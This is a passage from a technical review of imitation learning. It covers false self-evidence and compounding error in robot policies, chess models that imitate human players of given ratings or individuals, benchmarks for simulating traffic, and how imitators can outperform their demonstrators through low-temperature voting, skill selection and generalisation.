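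Vuorio and colleagues replaced the expert's help with exploration. Their imitator acts in the environment, and a second network learns to estimate the hidden fact from how the environment responds. They then use this network to estimate the hidden fact in the expert's recordings, and train a policy that takes the estimate as an extra input. In their tests, this policy outperformed ordinary cloning. They also prove that recordings alone are enough under strong assumptions, which no robot dataset comes close to meeting: the hidden fact never changes within a recording, there are infinitely many recordings of infinite length, and every action recurs infinitely often in every situation.

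Data collectors can instead withhold from demonstrators any information the policy won't have. The demonstrators' actions then reveal nothing extra, and the factor that causes the delusion cancels out. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) tested this in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* with a robot that had to pick up a block with the nearer hand. The block lay outside the camera's initial view. When the operators knew where it was and reached straight for it, the resulting policy picked the correct arm in 50% to 53% of trials, no better than chance. When they first made the robot lean over and look, the policy picked the correct arm in all 30 trials, and its success at the whole task rose from 40% or less to 60%. The team didn't check whether reaching with the wrong arm made the policy more likely to keep choosing that side, so the experiment measured the effect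 of the missing information but not the delusion itself.

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid some of the task information from human demonstrators, who had to explore as a result. Policies cloned from them did better on unseen tasks than policies cloned from fully informed demonstrators, both in peg insertion with a real robot and in video games. According to their theory, the error on new tasks scales with √(I/m), where I measures how much the demonstrator knows about the task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting that information to a quarter should help as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

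### Compounding error

A cloned policy can also fail through compounding error, even when nothing is hidden and there is only one demonstrator. Suppose a small mistake leaves the gripper a centimetre too far to the left. The demonstrator never made that mistake, so the data contain few examples from that position, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. That takes the gripper further from anything in the recordings.

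The standard calculation gives the policy a small probability ε of going wrong at each of H steps and assumes that it never recovers. A mistake at the first step spoils all H steps, one at the second spoils H − 1, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about εH²/2. *Continuous Vision-Language-Action Co-Learning with Semantic-Physical Alignment for Behavioral Cloning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to VLAs. If the policy makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps and the task takes 100 steps, it spends about five steps per run off course, compared with 0.1 if it could recover at once. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the time spent off course. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats this quadratic growth as the milder case, which applies when the situations and actions come from a fixed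 list, whereas robots mostly use continuous movements.

The effect can badly hurt the performance of a policy that predicts one action at a time. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports success rates for six such methods across 51 manipulation tasks. Plain cloning succeeded 0.5% of the time, and the best of the six reached 9.8%. The usual improvement is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out many of them before taking a new observation. The policy then has to react to unfamiliar situations less often, but it also responds more slowly to unexpected changes.

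Another approach is to collect examples of recovery. *InfraVLA* (2026) describes a robot that navigates using cameras mounted in its surroundings. The policy drives until it strays too far from the demonstrated path, and the program finds the stretch where it went astray. A supervisor takes over at a random point in that stretch and drives the robot back to the path. Only the drive back goes into the training data, so the policy learns to recover without learning the original mistake.

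Swamy and colleagues see latching as a form of compounding error, because the policy ends up with histories that no expert would produce. Vuorio and colleagues say the two problems are different in kind, which is the more useful view for diagnosis. A perfect predictor with unlimited data from the expert wouldn't make the small mistakes that start compounding error, but it would still misread its own pull of a lever as evidence of what the expert knew. More recordings of the same informed expert can therefore reduce compounding error without correcting this misreading.

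One kind of training nevertheless helps with both problems. In it, an expert labels the situations that the learner itself reaches. The best-known version, DAgger, was designed in 2010 to prevent compounding error. In the simulated running tasks, adding history to DAgger didn't cause the sharp decline that Swamy and colleagues had found when they added it to cloning.

### Memory in current robots

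Many VLAs have no memory, so they avoid most of the false evidence. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) notes that many models choose actions from only the current observation and robot state. Past actions can then mislead them only through traces in the scene, such as an arm already halfway to the wrong box. But these models also can't identify a demonstrator from earlier behaviour, so they depend on an instruction, a goal image or a label. Without one, they draw from the mixture again at each prediction.

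Action chunks make these new draws less frequent, but the robot's speed can change abruptly where one chunk gives way to the next. The Maniformer paper measured this mismatch after replacing some clean demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. It rose from 0.36 with clean data to 0.75 when half the demonstrations had detours. The paper suggests that the same situation may have been paired with more varied actions, as it would be if successive chunks followed different styles. Mixing between two styles can't be the whole explanation, because the mismatch was still 0.78 when 80% of the demonstrations had detours and one style dominated.

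Policies that take demonstrations as prompts need some memory. *ICLR* (2026) describes a policy whose history during training contains recorded actions, never its own predictions. Those actions all came from demonstrators, so nothing in training teaches the network to distinguish its own actions from a demonstrator's.

Memory also makes unfamiliar situations more common, because a policy can reach a familiar position through an unfamiliar history. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated robot that had to count its button presses to enter a seven-digit password. Training the network directly to report the count made it more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success at the task fell from 56% to 19%. The policy failed because the data lacked histories like the ones it produced. The expert had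 no hidden information, since the history shows every button press.

To fix this, they had a vision-language model pick out the few past moments that matter, such as each button press, and gave the policy only those. Runs with different hesitations and failed attempts then look alike to the policy. On four real-robot tasks, this method raised success rates by 70% over the best alternative they tested.

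It is unclear how strongly today's policies latch onto their own actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) examined policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, a common design in robotics. Older clones often copied their past actions too closely, but these policies' actions depended on their earlier ones much less than an expert's do. That should weaken latching and also make it harder for the policy to stay with one demonstrator.

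π0.7 combines several of these measures. Ai and colleagues give it up to six past frames, one second apart, and remove all of them from 30% of the training examples, so it also learns to act without a history. It predicts 50 actions at a time and carries out 15 or 25 before predicting again. The training data include runs in which a person took over from the policy. Just after a takeover, the past frames show the policy's movements while the recorded actions are the person's, much as in DAgger and counterfactual teaching. But a person who can see more than the cameras may still act on information that the policy never receives.

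## How closely do these policies reproduce particular people?

Engineers built most of the policies described so far to finish tasks, so a robot that folds shirts well counts as a success even if it doesn't fold them the way any particular person does. Chess and traffic simulation offer a stricter test of whether a policy simulates people, because researchers in both fields have trained networks to act as people do, mistakes included, and have measured how close they come.

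### Chess players of a given strength

A chess rating sums up a player's results in one number, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about three quarters of the time. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks called Maia on games from the website Lichess. Each learned from 12 million games between players in a single 100-point band, from 1100 up to 1900. The usual measure of success is move matching, the share of positions from unseen games in which the network's most probable move is the one the person played. The researchers excluded each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and rushed moves at the end of a game.

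Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated near its own band, matching 51% to 53% of their moves. The 1900 network matched only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100. Stockfish, a conventional engine far stronger than any human, matched 33% to 41%. Versions of Stockfish weakened by looking fewer moves ahead still matched strong players better than weak ones, so an engine can be as weak as a beginner and still choose different moves.

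These were nine separate networks, and their predictions could be inconsistent across skill levels. One might predict that players at its level would solve a position, the next that slightly better players would blunder in it, and a third that still better players would solve it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input, which makes the rating a prompt. Its predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original networks.

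*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the current version of Maia. On a shared test of 884,049 positions from fast games, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of the players' moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia networks. Allie, a network described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), matched 55.7%. It also imitates how long people think and when they resign.

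Accuracy seems to level off at around 50% for weak and middling players, and most of Maia-3's gains came on strong ones. Monroe and colleagues suspect that weaker players are too inconsistent to predict any better. Giving a small version of Maia-3 the seven previous positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly because it predicted weak players better. The earlier moves probably reveal something about who is playing, as the left turns did in the example of the two drivers. Giving the model 31 previous positions instead of seven didn't improve accuracy further.

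A score of 57% is hard to interpret because nobody knows what a perfect model would score. Suppose a player in some position would choose one move half the time, a second move 30% of the time and a third 20%. A perfect model predicts exactly those probabilities, yet its top move matches only half the time. To play like this person, the model has to sample from its probabilities, and then it matches even less often:

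$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

Move matching therefore gives the best score to a model that always plays the most common move. Such a model leaves out the player's occasional blunders, which is one way an imitator can become stronger than the people it imitates. The imitation loss on unseen games avoids this bias, but its lowest achievable value is also unknown.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found that chess programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76% to 98% of the raw data from Lichess accounts rated above 3000. A network trained on those games and prompted with "3000" would mostly imitate machines. After removing these accounts, Carlson found that a mid-sized Maia-3 matched 60% to 63% of moves by players rated above 2500. That test kept most of the opening moves, which are easier to predict, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 57.1%.

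### Models of single players

A network can match players rated 1500 as a group without playing like any one of them. If half of them always answer a certain opening with one move and half with another, a model that picks each move half the time matches the group's move frequencies exactly, even though each player always makes the same move.

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) modeled individual players by further training a copy of Maia on each of 400 people's games. These personal models matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the best of the nine Maias. They needed a lot of data. With 40,000 games from a player, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0%, but with 1,000 games it fell from 52.7% to 49.7%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games by starting each new player from a blend of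 similar players the network had already been trained on, which raised accuracy from about 51% to 53.2%.

Even gains this small are enough to recognise a player from many games, which is much easier than predicting that player's next move. Given 100 complete games by an unknown member of the 400, the personal model with the most correct predictions belonged to the right player 98% of the time. To illustrate, suppose the right model predicts 55% of moves and each wrong one 50%, with independent errors. Over 3,000 moves (100 games of 30 moves), the right model makes on average 150 more correct predictions than any given wrong model, with a standard deviation of about 39. The chance that at least one of the 399 wrong models does better is only about 2%. Over a single game, the average difference is 1.5 with a standard deviation of nearly 4, so one game is weak evidence of who played it.

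The method closest to a prompted policy comes from Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*. They trained one network on 47,864 chess players and gave each player a "style vector", 256 numbers that adjust the shared network. Changing the vector changes whom the network imitates. They identified players 94.4% of the time by fitting a new vector to 100 games and looking for the closest match. The network matched 45% to 69% of moves, depending on the player. Averaging two players' vectors produces a style that no recorded person had, which is a modest case of the recombination that janus valued in GPT.

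Omi and colleagues did the same for 2,000 players of Rocket League, a football game played with cars, where the network outputs throttle, steering, jumps and other controls. The network identified 86.7% of players and got every control right in 44% to 72% of predictions. Players often hold the same controls from one moment to the next, so this range can't be compared with the chess range. The result is still the best evidence here that a style vector can select an individual in something like motor control.

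Much of what identifies a chess player is memorised opening play. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, built a network that recognises players but can't play. It picked the right person out of 2,844 in 98% of cases from full games and in 86% when they removed the opening. A crude comparison of opening moves alone reached 93%. When they split one person's games as White by the first move, the two groups were on average as far apart as the games of different people. A model can thus learn a person's opening repertoire and miss what stays constant when that person plays other openings.

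Individual top players are harder to model. The same network identified only 31% of high-ranked players among 2,157 candidates, but it had trained only on amateurs. For players rated above 2500, Carlson found that adding a player's identity lowered the loss by only 0.3% to 1.5%. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) fitted Maia-2 to 16 champions and leading grandmasters of the past, including Fischer and Kasparov, and average move-matching accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%.

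Sogliuzzo and colleagues then let the fitted models look ahead before moving. Move matching fell sharply to 26.3%, but the overall distribution of a model's moves came closer to the player's. The distance between the two fell from 0.141 to 0.101, compared with about 0.046 between two sets of games by the same player. The researchers see this as a sign that move matching misses style, but they warn that search may just have smoothed the distribution. The models without search also always played their most probable move, which leaves out a player's rarer choices and should make their distribution look less human. Even with a closer overall distribution, a model that picks a different move from the player about three times in four is a poor simulation of that person's decisions.

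All these tests take positions from real games, so the model never has to continue from positions its own moves created. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) fitted models to eight leading grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against players outside the group. Hanna then had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 held-out games between the grandmasters themselves.

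For every grandmaster, the player's own model predicted unseen moves better than the other seven did. Yet knowing the player raised the probability of the move played by less than 1% in relative terms, on average. In the simulated games, the distance between the simulated and real mix of openings (0 for identical, 1 for no overlap) fell from 0.555 with generic models to 0.437 with personal ones. Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight names, and the correct assignment gave the closest match.

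This method left the distance for wins, draws and losses at 0.163. A different way of fitting the models reduced that distance from 0.164 to 0.150 but did little for openings. Some of the remaining distance is noise, because each pair had played only 25 to 131 real games. Even perfect personal models would have had an expected distance of about 0.32 for openings and 0.11 for results. The models also could not resign or agree to a draw, and Hanna used Stockfish to steer all of them away from bad moves, so the games reflect both the imitation and the engine's corrections.

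### Simulated traffic

Companies that build self-driving cars test them in simulation, where the other traffic must react as people would. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, set up a public contest for models of this traffic, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The paper of the same name (Montali et al., 2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, so a model must produce rare manoeuvres about as often as people do.

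The model receives one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, as *UniMM* (2025) describes, with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene. The scoring program measures each one's speed, acceleration and turning, its distance from other objects and the road edge, and whether it collides or leaves the road. For each feature, it makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up how probable the recorded value was. If 40% of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same bin as its recorded speed, that moment gets 0.4. In simplified form, the score is

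$$M = \sum_F w_F\, m_F, \qquad m_F = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \hat p_F(f_t)\Big)$$

where f with the index t is the recorded value of feature F at time t, p̂ is the histogram, T is the number of time steps and the weights w add up to 1. The program averages over road users and scenes.

The winner of the first contest, *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), scored 0.5168. The best recent scores are 0.7865 for *AutoWorld* (2026), which learned by imitation alone, and 0.7857 for *RLFTSim* (2026), which added RL fine-tuning aimed at realism. Part of that rise comes from changes in the scoring. The 2025 version has different weights and, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), also counts cars that run red lights. SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version in *Systematic Benchmarking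 of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

As with move matching, a perfect model would score below 1, because it would spread its simulations over everything a driver might have done, and the driver did only one of those things. A score of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that the traffic is 79% realistic. Collision rates are easier to interpret, because real traffic has almost no collisions. On a second set of recorded driving, *AutoWorld* reports a collision rate of 8.14%, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method. Even the leading model's simulated traffic therefore has collisions much more often than real traffic, which matters for safety tests.

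The score is also a poor measure of how well a simulator reproduces individual drivers. Suppose half of all drivers always follow closely and half always keep a long gap, and one second of history isn't enough to tell which kind a driver is. A good simulator would make a car follow closely throughout 16 of its 32 futures and keep a long gap throughout the other 16. A worse one would make every car switch between the two habits at random during each future. At any given moment, about half the gaps would be short in both simulators, so their distance histograms would match. Abrupt switching would lower the score for acceleration, but gradual switching might not. The memoryless clone has the same weakness, and the contest's main score was not designed to detect it.

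Some traffic models take prompts for particular cars. *ECoSim* (2026) accepts a sketched path, a written instruction or a numerical code, and can transfer a code from one car to another in a similar situation. But a sketch or an instruction describes what a car should do in the next few seconds, and doesn't identify a driver whose habits should carry over to other roads.

### Realistic movement and human aims

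These models are meant to simulate the traffic around a self-driving car, and a high realism score doesn't show that a model could drive the car itself. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested several policies in both roles. One was SMART, a traffic model trained to imitate 52 days of human driving. The others learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of a policy drive among each other and receive rewards.

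SMART was the most realistic, scoring 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play held close to a small amount of human data and 0.68 for pure self-play. But SMART collided more and completed fewer of its drives, even though the people in its recordings were presumably trying to arrive without hitting anything. Compounding error could explain this without any difference in aims.

Matching a player's moves in chess also doesn't show whether a model has captured the player's goals. A player who wants to win and one who would be happy with a draw will both recapture after losing a queen, and a model of either will predict that move. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to change what the player needs from the game while keeping the position the same, for example by comparing a last round in which a draw is enough to win the tournament with one in which it is not. The Maia models receive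 positions and ratings but not the stakes, so they can only average over such differences.

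## How can an imitator outperform everyone it imitates?

An imitator can outperform the players it learns from because even good players sometimes make random mistakes, and a policy that has learned what they usually do can leave those mistakes out. Players also have different strengths, so a policy could learn openings from someone who is weak in endgames, and endgames from someone who is weak in openings. In 2022, some readers concluded that Gato could not surpass the agents that supplied its data, however much it was scaled, because it learned by imitation. One reply at the time called this a common mistake and estimated, by a rough count, that Gato already matched or beat its experts on about a third of its tasks.

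Engineers can help an imitator outperform its demonstrators by discarding bad episodes before training, as Reed and colleagues did for Gato. If an agent fails half the time because it sometimes picks a poor grasp, its successful episodes contain mostly good grasps, and a policy that imitates only those can succeed more often than the agent did. This method requires measuring outcomes. Imitation alone could also remove slips or combine demonstrators' strengths, which is more surprising because the imitation loss trains the policy to predict every recorded slip.

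### Why faithful imitation stops at the average

Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for a model that earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts it learned from. In their basic setting, k experts face the same situations and supply equal shares of the data, and the reward for an action depends only on the situation and the action. An ideal imitator's policy at temperature 1 is then the equal-weight mixture of the experts' policies, so its expected reward R is the average of theirs:

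$$R(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the imitator can't beat the best expert.

The proof covers single decisions, but it extends to whole tasks if the imitator remembers everything that has happened. As the example of the two drivers showed, such an imitator behaves at temperature 1 as if it had picked one demonstrator at random and followed it to the end. Its average return is therefore the average of the demonstrators' returns, as long as they all start from the same situations and have no information that it lacks.

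An imitator without memory can perform above or below this limit. Suppose a task requires two correct button presses. One demonstrator always gets the first press right and the second wrong, and another does the opposite, so neither ever finishes. A memoryless clone is right half the time at each press and finishes one run in four. A clone with memory would never finish, because after a correct first press it would copy the demonstrator who always gets the second one wrong. In Zhan and colleagues' grid experiment, mixing instead made the clone do far worse than either agent it copied.

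### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose five chess players face a position with one best move. Each of them finds it 40% of the time and otherwise plays a blunder, and each has a different favourite blunder. In equal amounts of data from all five, the best move has a probability of 40% and each blunder has 12%. At temperature 1, the imitator plays the best move 40% of the time, just as the players do. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so the chance of the best move becomes

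$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 5 \times 0.12^2} \approx 0.69$$

Near temperature 0, the imitator always plays the best move.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts. Each recorded move counts as a ballot, and the winning move needs only more ballots than any other, which may be well under half. Every player in the example plays their own blunder more often than the best move, so if each could name only one move, nobody would name the best one. The best move wins because it is the only one that all five play often.

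The vote fails when enough players make the same mistake. If all five share one blunder, it has a probability of 60%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 then cuts the chance of the best move from 40% to 31%, and near 0 the imitator is always wrong. Four players sharing a blunder are enough to outvote the best move, by 48% to 40%, but three are not, because their shared blunder has a probability of only 36%. One player's blunder can also outvote the best move if that player supplies more than two thirds of the data.

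An imitator sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when it would do so by always taking the most probable action. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does in two special cases, which correspond to the two arguments in the 2022 reply. In the first, a single expert plays the best move except when acting at random. Suppose there are 20 legal moves and the expert plays at random 90% of the time. The best move has a probability of 14.5% and every other move has 4.5%, so near temperature 0 the imitator plays perfectly. In the second case, there are several experts, each perfect in a different kind of situation and random in all others. With ten such experts, the mixture again gives the best move 14.5% and every other move 4.5% in any situation.

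Both cases assume that errors spread evenly over all possible actions, but human errors rarely do. Beginners who don't see a trap tend to make the same mistake, which is to take the undefended piece.

The temperature formula that Zhang and colleagues write down differs from the usual one. The usual method in effect divides the logarithm of each probability by the temperature τ, but theirs divides the probability q itself:

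$$\pi_\tau(a) = \frac{e^{q_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q_b/\tau}}$$

If the best move and the five blunders are the only legal moves in the five players' position, this formula gives the best move a probability of 21% at temperature 1 and 26% at temperature 0.5. The usual method gives 40% and 69%. Under both formulas, the probability of choosing the most probable action approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0, so the theorems hold either way. The experiments are described as if temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, which is true only of the usual method.

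### Chess models that beat their players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

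At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere in the paper the rating given for the 1000 model is about 1450. Even at 1450, its expected score against the strongest players in its training data would be about 93%. The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers examined 100 games that the first model had played at the low temperature. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after 100 alternative moves drawn at temperature 1. The low temperature raised the average chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time instead of 23%. Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions, some with gains of more than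 five points. The average gain per move was small, but the model made about 38 moves per game. The pattern fits the theory, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and a vote can remove the blunder if other players usually avoid it.

Some of the improvement over temperature 1 may come from reducing the network's own errors. A low temperature also makes the network less likely to draw a move that none of the players would have made, which reduces Greenblatt's problem of a good predictor that generates badly. But removing these errors would at best bring the network up to the average level of its players, so it couldn't explain how a model that had seen nobody rated above 1000 came to play at 1450.

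Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model gained nothing because its data were less diverse. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. If so, the mistakes that remain at 1500 are largely shared among players. To check whether the data were less diverse, they measured how evenly players' moves were spread in roughly 3,000 positions per dataset, each of which occurred more than 100 times. Moves were most varied in the data capped at 1000 and least varied in the data capped at 1500.

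This is weak evidence, since it compares only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. Alternatively, a network of this size that isn't given the board position may reach about 1500 whatever it learns from, which would explain why the first two models ended up at nearly the same level. Training a larger network on the same 1500 data would help decide between the two explanations.

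An artificial test gives clearer support for the role of diversity. Five simulated experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a randomly distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels outperformed the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised. In the five-player example, each player already knew the best move and played it 40% of the time.

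### When experts know different things

Voting only helps if the experts face the same situations and make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call outperforming experts through voting "skill denoising" and distinguish it from two other ways to outperform them, "skill selection" and "skill generalisation". They tested all three by training language models on text about invented people and places. Simulated experts wrote the text, each from their own partly false set of beliefs, and the models then had to complete sentences with the correct fact.

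In the denoising test, each expert knew a randomly chosen 20% of the facts and believed randomly altered versions of the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The number of experts matters because each expert repeats the same false belief every time. With five experts, only about a quarter of the questions would have two or more experts who knew the answer. With 100 experts, about 20 would know the answer to each question, while the false answers would be scattered over many alternatives.

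Skill selection does not need a vote. It works when experts supply more data on the subjects they know, so that in each situation the better expert has more weight. The proof that faithful imitation can't beat the best expert no longer applies, because it assumed equal weights everywhere. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a temperature-1 imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\big(r_a(o) - r_b(o)\big)\,\big(g_a(o) - g_b(o)\big)\Big] > 0$$

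Here r is an expert's expected reward in situation o, and g is that expert's share of the data for that situation. The condition holds when experts who supply more of the data tend to be more skilled. It is necessary but not sufficient, because it also holds when one of two experts is better at everything and supplies most of the data. In that case, no mixture of the two can beat the better expert at temperature 1.

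Suppose one robot operator succeeds at folding 90% of the time and at washing up 30% of the time, and another has the opposite record. If the two tasks are equally common, each operator averages 60%. If each supplies 80% of the recordings for the task they do well, the imitator draws on the better operator 80% of the time:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

The imitator succeeds 78% of the time on both tasks, with no change in temperature. If the operators contributed equal shares of the data, it would succeed 60% of the time, as they do. Selection can also help when the non-experts share a misconception that would win a simple vote, provided they contribute little data on that subject.

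Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing the facts into 5,000 subjects and varying how strongly the experts kept to subjects they knew. The model's accuracy rose as the experts specialised more. With enough experts, it was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

Skill generalisation covers questions that none of the experts could answer. One expert might know who wrote a certain book and another might know where that author was born, but neither could say where the book's author was born, so the model has to combine the two facts. After training on every individual fact and on 80,000 combinations that one expert knew, the model correctly answered 34% of the combinations that no expert knew. Guessing based on which words occur together scored 20%. Rephrasing the individual facts in more varied ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Letting it write out the intermediate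 step raised accuracy to more than 60%, because each step was then a fact that some expert had known.

Generalisation is closest to the recombination that janus valued in GPT, and it was the hardest of the three to achieve. A robot would do the equivalent by combining one operator's way of grasping with another's way of pouring, in a sequence neither had performed. But the questions in these tests each have a few correct answers in a fixed form of words, which makes wrong answers easy to outvote, whereas two people never move a robot arm in exactly the same way.

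### Tests in control and robotics

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether a policy can combine its demonstrators' strengths in a control task. The agent had to get through three small grid worlds in a row by unlocking a door, passing through a gap in a strip of lava and reaching a goal in an empty room. Each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert in one world and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The learned policy averaged a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator.

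Ordinary cloning did not produce this result. The training program knew which demonstrator had produced each recording, and it estimated how skilled each one was in each situation. It treated demonstrator i's behaviour as a blend of a good policy π* and random choice among n actions:

$$\pi_i(a \mid o) = \rho_i(o)\,\pi^*(a \mid o) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(o)}{n}$$

The expertise ρ lies between 0 (random) and 1 (perfect). Training estimates the expertise levels and the good policy together, and only the good policy acts afterwards. The method therefore gives more weight to demonstrators where they are skilled, even if they supply no more data there. The simulated demonstrators made exactly the kind of errors the formula assumes, which favoured the method. The policy's advantage over the best demonstrator disappeared as the demonstrators improved. When they acted correctly at least half the time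 in their weaker worlds, the best demonstrator scored 0.90 and the policy 0.86.

With human data the gains were smaller. Beliaev and colleagues used recordings of six people steering a simulated robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of operators, modelling their expertise raised the average success rate from 61.6% to 66.4%. When the training data came from all six operators, this method and ordinary cloning both reached 78%. The study compared only the policies, so it doesn't show whether any of them outperformed the operators.

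*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling operators can make a policy worse. It used the same nut task, with two experienced and two inexperienced operators. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds to finish, policies succeeded 57% of the time when trained on the experienced pair, 52% when trained on the inexperienced pair, and only 47% when trained on an equal mix of the two. Pooling also hurt when both operators were experienced. With 40 demonstrations and a 25-second limit, policies trained on one of them had about 1.8 times the odds of success of policies trained on both. The policies acted with little random noise, so errors from sampling actions are unlikely to explain the difference.

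Guo and colleagues consider the operators' different speeds a plausible cause. The inexperienced operators took almost twice as long per demonstration, so nearly identical observations could be paired with a fast movement in one recording and a slow one in another. Policies trained only on the inexperienced pair also took about twice as long to get from grasp to success as policies trained on the experienced pair. A vote between the two inexperienced operators can't remove this error because both were slow.

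Pooling still helped when it made the dataset larger. Adding inexperienced operators' demonstrations to an existing set from experienced operators raised success in all four comparisons. The benefit of the extra data outweighed the harm from conflict between operators, but this is an ordinary benefit of more data and doesn't depend on the operators making different mistakes.

Voting is also harder with robot demonstrators because they follow plans. A chess board shows nearly everything that matters, so a good move is good whoever made the earlier ones, but a camera image doesn't show which of several ways of grasping a block the demonstrator had in mind. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built simulated demonstrators that, like people, follow smooth plans that vary from one attempt to the next. On two tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost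 completely, while policies that committed to 25 steps at a time did much better. Park and Levine generated fresh demonstrations throughout training, so a shortage of data can't explain the failures.

Park and Levine then had the demonstrators make a new plan at every step, so that consecutive actions no longer belonged to the same plan. The gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but didn't close. They conclude that both broken plans and compounding error may contribute to it. Voting separately at each step could therefore pick a series of movements that are each common in the data but don't work together.

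Lowering the temperature may also make little difference in VLAs. Those that output actions as tokens normally take the most probable one already. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared this with sampling on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. The policy succeeded 42.7% of the time with the most probable tokens and 43.8% at temperature 0.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They explain that VLAs fine-tuned on a task often memorise the demonstrations, which concentrates the probability on so few actions that repeated samples are nearly the same. Drawing four complete action sequences and keeping the most probable one raised success to 46.8%. Choosing between whole sequences may work better than choosing token by token, for the same reason that committing to a plan does.

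Robots can also outperform their operators when engineers add software that speeds up the movements an imitated policy produces. In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran imitation-trained policies up to 4 times as fast as the demonstrations in simulation and up to 3.2 times as fast on real robots. Their software smooths the movements, adjusts the speed to each movement's complexity and compensates for system delays.

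### Whose behaviour does a sharpened policy reproduce?

A policy that outperforms all its demonstrators no longer simulates any of them accurately. At temperature 1, the imitator of the five chess players finds the best move as often as they do. Near temperature 0, it plays the moves they have in common without their individual blunders, so it finds the best move every time. Any one of the players would get ten such positions right in a row only about once in 10,000 attempts.

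The network is the same at both temperatures, so its predictions can still describe the players accurately even when the moves selected from them do not. Janus's description therefore fits the network better than the complete system. The same applies to any robot that always takes the most probable action.

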